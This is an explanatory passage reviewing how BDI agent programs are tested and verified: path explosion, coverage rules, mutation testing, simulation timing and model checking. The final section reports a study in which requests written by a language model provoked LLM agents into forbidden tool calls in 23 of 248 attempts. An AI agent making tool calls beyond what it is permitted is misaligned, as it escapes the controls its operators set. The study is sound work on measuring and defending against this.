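A tester can run all 26 paths of the ticket program, but not the trillions of paths through a larger one. If a program has about 10¹³ paths, 50,000 tests would cover only 0.0000005% of them, which falls far short of the all-paths criterion. The failed paths are especially hard to cover because ordinary runs seldom reach them. Winikoff and Cranefield therefore concluded in 2014 that testing a whole BDI system cannot give assurance that it is correct.

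Software teams usually test individual components (unit testing) and groups of components (integration testing) before the whole system. Winikoff and Cranefield doubt that these smaller tests can make up for the limits of whole-system testing. A sub-goal is hard to test in every situation where the agent might attempt it, so passing its tests is weak evidence that the goal above it will work. They compare this to ant colony optimisation, a method in which many simple simulated ants search together for good solutions, because testing one ant does little to show whether the colony works.

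The comparison is loose, because a sub-goal depends on other parts of the program in a more limited way, through the state in which earlier plans leave the agent and its surroundings. If a programmer can write down what a plan needs, such as enough money in the account for the express gate, a tester can check the plan under that condition and separately check that the condition always holds when the agent uses the plan. But the express-gate and bicycle faults both arose because the programmer had overlooked such a condition, and tests based on the same understanding would probably not cover it either.

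### Five options and their costs

Winikoff and Cranefield consider five ways to respond. One is to keep goal-plan trees shallow and sparse. Without its bottom layer of goals, the smallest tree in their analysis would have 2,946 paths, which a test harness could easily run. Another is to disable failure handling. They reject both because these restrictions remove the main benefits of BDI agents, flexibility and the ability to recover. In their example with unreliable actions, disabling failure handling raises the top goal's failure rate from under 1% to 72%. But a programmer could apply either one to only part of a program, such as by disabling retries where a second attempt could be dangerous.

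A third option is to make testing more sophisticated. Testers could use knowledge of the domain and a model of how the environment is likely to fail, or look for regularities among the paths. They could also use evolutionary testing, in which an algorithm repeatedly modifies test cases and keeps those that challenge the agent most. These methods take work to develop, and Winikoff and Cranefield saw little reason for optimism given the number of paths.

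Winikoff and Cranefield saw more promise in formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program has a certain property. In 2014, however, these methods could not yet handle agent systems of industrial size.

The last option is to deploy agents with caution. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that training, examining and certifying pilots or surgeons does not guarantee that they will act appropriately in every situation. Where mistakes could have dire consequences, the surrounding system therefore needs safeguards, such as a process that double-checks information or a backup like a co-pilot. This means paying for the safeguards and accepting some remaining risk.

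The analogy also weakens their case against testing. An examiner sees a pilot handle a limited number of situations and infers how the pilot would handle the rest, so certification relies on incomplete tests. An agent, unlike a pilot, can take such an examination thousands of times. But every copy of an agent has the same faults, so a second copy would not check the first as well as a co-pilot checks a pilot.

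### What incomplete testing can establish

The path counts rule out exhaustive testing for all but small programs, but a smaller set of tests may still find faults, because a single fault often affects many paths. In 96 of the 165 paths through the go-home program, the agent tries to cycle after it has walked to the station or the bus stop and left its bicycle at the office. A tester who tried a few of the 165 paths at random would probably find this fault.

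Random testing can also estimate how often an agent misbehaves. If a proportion p of runs go wrong, the probability that n independent runs all go right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A tester who sees 3,000 correct runs in a row can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one run in 1,000 goes wrong. This calculation does not depend on the number of paths, so the result is the same for a program with 26 paths as for one with 24 trillion.

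The express-gate fault shows how this might work. Suppose the agent tries the ticket machine first in half of its runs, the machine takes the fare and jams in 5% of those, and the agent then chooses the express gate half the time. One run in 80 would expose the fault, and 240 random runs would have a 95% chance of exposing it at least once.

Showing by sampling that fewer than one run in a million goes wrong takes about three million correct runs, and changing the program means starting again. The estimate also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Testers can make rare failures more common and correct for this afterwards, but only if they know how common those failures really are. Winikoff and Cranefield's pessimism about testing is therefore still largely justified for agents whose rare mistakes could kill someone, though for many other agents, evidence of a failure rate below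 one in a thousand would be useful assurance.

### Experiments with planted faults and written requirements

Researchers can plant faults in a program to measure how well a set of tests finds them. In *Towards Automated Testing of Multi-Agent Systems Using Prometheus Design Models*, Rehman, Nadeem and Sindhu (2019) did this with a banking system written in JACK. Its three agents use 14 plans to manage accounts and convert currencies. The researchers drew a graph of the system's goals and plans and planted six faults, such as a plan whose condition was always false. They then compared several coverage rules.

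| What the tests must cover | Tests | Planted faults found (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal | 5 | 2 |
| Every scenario in the design | 6 | 2 |
| Every agent and every capability (a group of related plans) | 6 | 2 |
| Every plan | 8 | 2 |
| Every link between goals and plans | 13 | 5 |
| Every loop, run zero times, once and more than once | 8 | 2 |

Covering every link between goals and plans was clearly the most effective rule. It missed only a fault that prevented a loop from running. (The text of the paper credits loop coverage alone with finding that fault, but the results also list it under goal and scenario coverage.)

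Thirteen tests is probably a best case, because Rehman and colleagues chose the smallest sets after running the tests several times and seeing which faults they found. The planted faults were also fairly easy to expose, because each stopped part of the system from working, and any test that reached that part would reveal the fault, whatever had happened before. The rule does not require tests of what happens when one plan follows the failure of another, which makes it weaker than Winikoff's branch coverage. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about faults that depend on the agent's history.

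Rehman and colleagues worked out the correct results by hand, which would be impractical for thousands of random runs. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues, including Winikoff, automated this step in *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems* (2022). They write each requirement as a condition, a trigger and an expected result. For example, if a resident has dependants, then once the resident starts responding to a fire, he or she must eventually set off to where the dependants are. Software searches the logs of a run for every time the requirement applied and checks what the agent did next.

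They tried this on a BDI simulation of how residents behave in a bushfire, part of a planning tool that emergency services were trialling. In logs covering 40 simulated residents, the software found 7,462 occasions when one of nine requirements applied, and reported a violation on six of them. In all six, the run had ended before the resident began to evacuate, and the violations disappeared when the team ran the simulation longer.

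The team also planted 35 errors in the logs, and the software found them all. The errors were in the logs, not the program, so this shows that the software can recognise bad behaviour, but not that the tests would have provoked it. The software also reports requirements that never applied during the test runs, so testers can see what they have not yet tested.

A year later, three members of the team, Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2023), applied the same kind of requirement to individual goals and plans in *A Behaviour-Driven Approach for Testing Requirements via User and System Stories*. Their example was a small search-and-rescue program for drones. They assessed their tests by mutation testing, which involves making many small changes to a program and counting how many of the altered versions, or mutants, the tests detect. The tests detected 92% of all the mutants and 95% of those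 in code that the tests reached.

One mutant that escaped the tests treated an area as fully explored however little of it the drone had covered. Under the requirements, the goal had to succeed once the drone had explored more than 95% of the area, but nothing prohibited it from succeeding earlier. Adding that prohibition and a test for it exposed the mutant. This is a good argument for unit tests, since the team found a gap in the requirements by examining a single goal.

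The high scores do not resolve Winikoff and Cranefield's concern, however, because the mutation tool could not make changes specific to the agent language, such as altering the order in which an agent considers its plans. Huang (2016), in *Mutation for Multi-Agent Systems*, had already designed mutations for Jason and showed that they could reproduce real faults in Jason programs. Such mutations would better indicate whether tests can find the faults particular to BDI agents.

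### When the simulator hides a fault

Many tests of autonomous agents have to take place in simulation, where the results can depend on how the simulator represents time. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, demonstrated this with a group of drones that must keep a circular formation around a moving leader. In a discrete-event simulation, time advances from one event to the next, and the developer decides what counts as an event. Baiardi and her co-authors compared three levels of detail, with 100 runs for each setting:

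- All drones complete a full cycle of sensing, deciding and acting at the same moment.
- Each drone completes its cycle at its own time.
- Each drone's sensing, deciding and acting are separate events, with delays between them.

With one cycle per second and no variation in the drones' timing, the formation held at the two coarser levels of simulation but broke down at the most detailed one. At two cycles per second, it held at the most detailed level too. When the drones' timing varied, the formation could also break down at the middle level. A developer who used only the coarsest simulation would have concluded that the program worked.

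Baiardi and colleagues then ran the same code outside the simulator and saw errors similar to those in the most detailed simulation. The drones in this test were concurrent processes on a desktop computer, though Baiardi and colleagues call it a real-world deployment. They had also deliberately written simple programs that relied on the drones staying in step.

However, the experiment exposes a gap in both of Winikoff's measures. The leader and the followers each have one plan, so their goal-plan trees contain no choice between plans. A tester could cover every path through those trees and still miss the fault, because it lies in the timing.

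### Checking every execution

Model checking aims to examine every execution of a program instead of a sample. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that does this for BDI programs. The user specifies a property in a formal language that can refer to beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. In an auction, for example, the property might be that the highest bidder eventually believes it has won.

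The model checker runs the program and stores each state it reaches, including what the agents believe and intend. Where several things could happen next, it follows one possibility. When that run ends or reaches a state it has already stored, the checker returns to the most recent choice with an untried possibility and follows that instead. If it finds a run that violates the property, it reports that run. If it tries every possibility without finding a violation, it has proved that the property holds for every execution in the model.

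The checker stops following a path when it reaches a state it has already reached before, so it does not have to explore every path separately. If a ticket costs the same from the machine and at the counter, both purchases can lead to the same state, and the checker explores what follows only once. If the machine jams and the agent pays twice, its account balance is different, so the checker treats this as a new state and tries the express gate from there. It would therefore find the overdraft that tests chosen for branch coverage can miss. Because different paths can lead to the same state, the number of paths is a poor guide to how hard a program is to verify.

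The proof is only as good as the model of the environment. If the model assumes that a jammed machine never keeps the fare, the checker will find no overdraft and wrongly confirm that the program is safe. Proving that an agent will hold a belief also does not show that the belief will be true. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a BDI agent to control a rover that inspects stored nuclear waste, partly because a model checker can examine the code that the agent will actually run. One property they suggest is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination, but a faulty sensor could make that belief false.

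Winikoff and Cranefield considered model checking promising in 2014. Verifying a sub-goal covers all its possible executions, so the results for several sub-goals can be combined in a way that test results cannot. But they judged the technique "still limited to quite small systems", citing Dennis and her colleagues. In one example that Dennis and her colleagues checked, two robots cleared two pieces of rubbish from a five-by-five grid. Verifying a single property took nine hours and involved 23,655 states. An earlier method, which translated the program for a faster model checker called Spin, took 65 seconds. In their other examples, the number of states grew exponentially as they added agents.

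Ten years after the 2014 article, the systems being verified were still modest in size. In *Model Checking of vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet (2024) verified the decisions of three mobile robots that carry workpieces around a warehouse. They wrote the decision rules in a specialised agent language and translated them automatically for two established model checkers, NuSMV and Storm.

| | One delivery per robot | Three deliveries per robot |
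|---|---|---|
| States | 1,799 | 45,743 |
| Time to build the model | 90 seconds | almost 7 hours |
| Time to check it with NuSMV | 2 seconds | 24 minutes |

These times are for a laptop, and checking is much faster than in the 2011 system. Building the model is now the slow part, and the number of states still grows quickly. The scenario with three deliveries per robot also mixes two routes, which adds some of the states. To find errors sooner, Yang and Holvoet also check each robot alone, then every combination in which each robot has one delivery. An error in one of these smaller cases shows that the full specification is unsound, but they do not claim that finding none proves it sound.

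Their robots can fail at picking up a workpiece, dropping it, charging or moving. The programmer has to specify the effects of each action and, for some analyses, the probability that it succeeds. Storm can then calculate the probability that a property holds, which a tester would otherwise estimate from random runs. The calculation covers every execution in the model, but a wrong probability in the specification can make the result wrong. Random tests of the actual robots would not depend on that probability, so each method can be used to check the other.

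### Coverage for agents built on language models

Researchers have also begun to measure test coverage for agents built on language models. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) studied ten workflows in which several such agents share the work. In an airline's customer-service system, for example, one agent receives each request and passes it either to an agent that answers questions or to one that changes seats. Kahani and Bagherzadeh map which tools each agent may and may not call, and which agents can hand over to one another. They use a language model to write requests intended to exercise each of these connections. The tests exercised 54 of 75 permitted tool connections and 36 of 48 handovers. Of 248 attempts to provoke a forbidden tool call, 23 succeeded. Kahani and Bagherzadeh note that even full coverage would not guarantee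 that the agents' answers were correct or safe.

Their measure resembles branch coverage, since it tracks whether the tests have used each connection at least once. Winikoff and Cranefield's formulas for counting paths do not directly apply to language model agents. The formulas require a fixed set of plans for each goal, a fixed sequence of steps in each plan and a rule that the agent never retries a failed plan. A language model can choose its next step as it goes, call the same tool repeatedly and word each call differently. In the airline system, the agents can also hand a conversation back and forth, so the number of possible paths has no limit unless the developer sets one. The same request can also lead to different actions on different occasions, so a tester has to repeat a test to learn how reliably an agent refuses a forbidden call.
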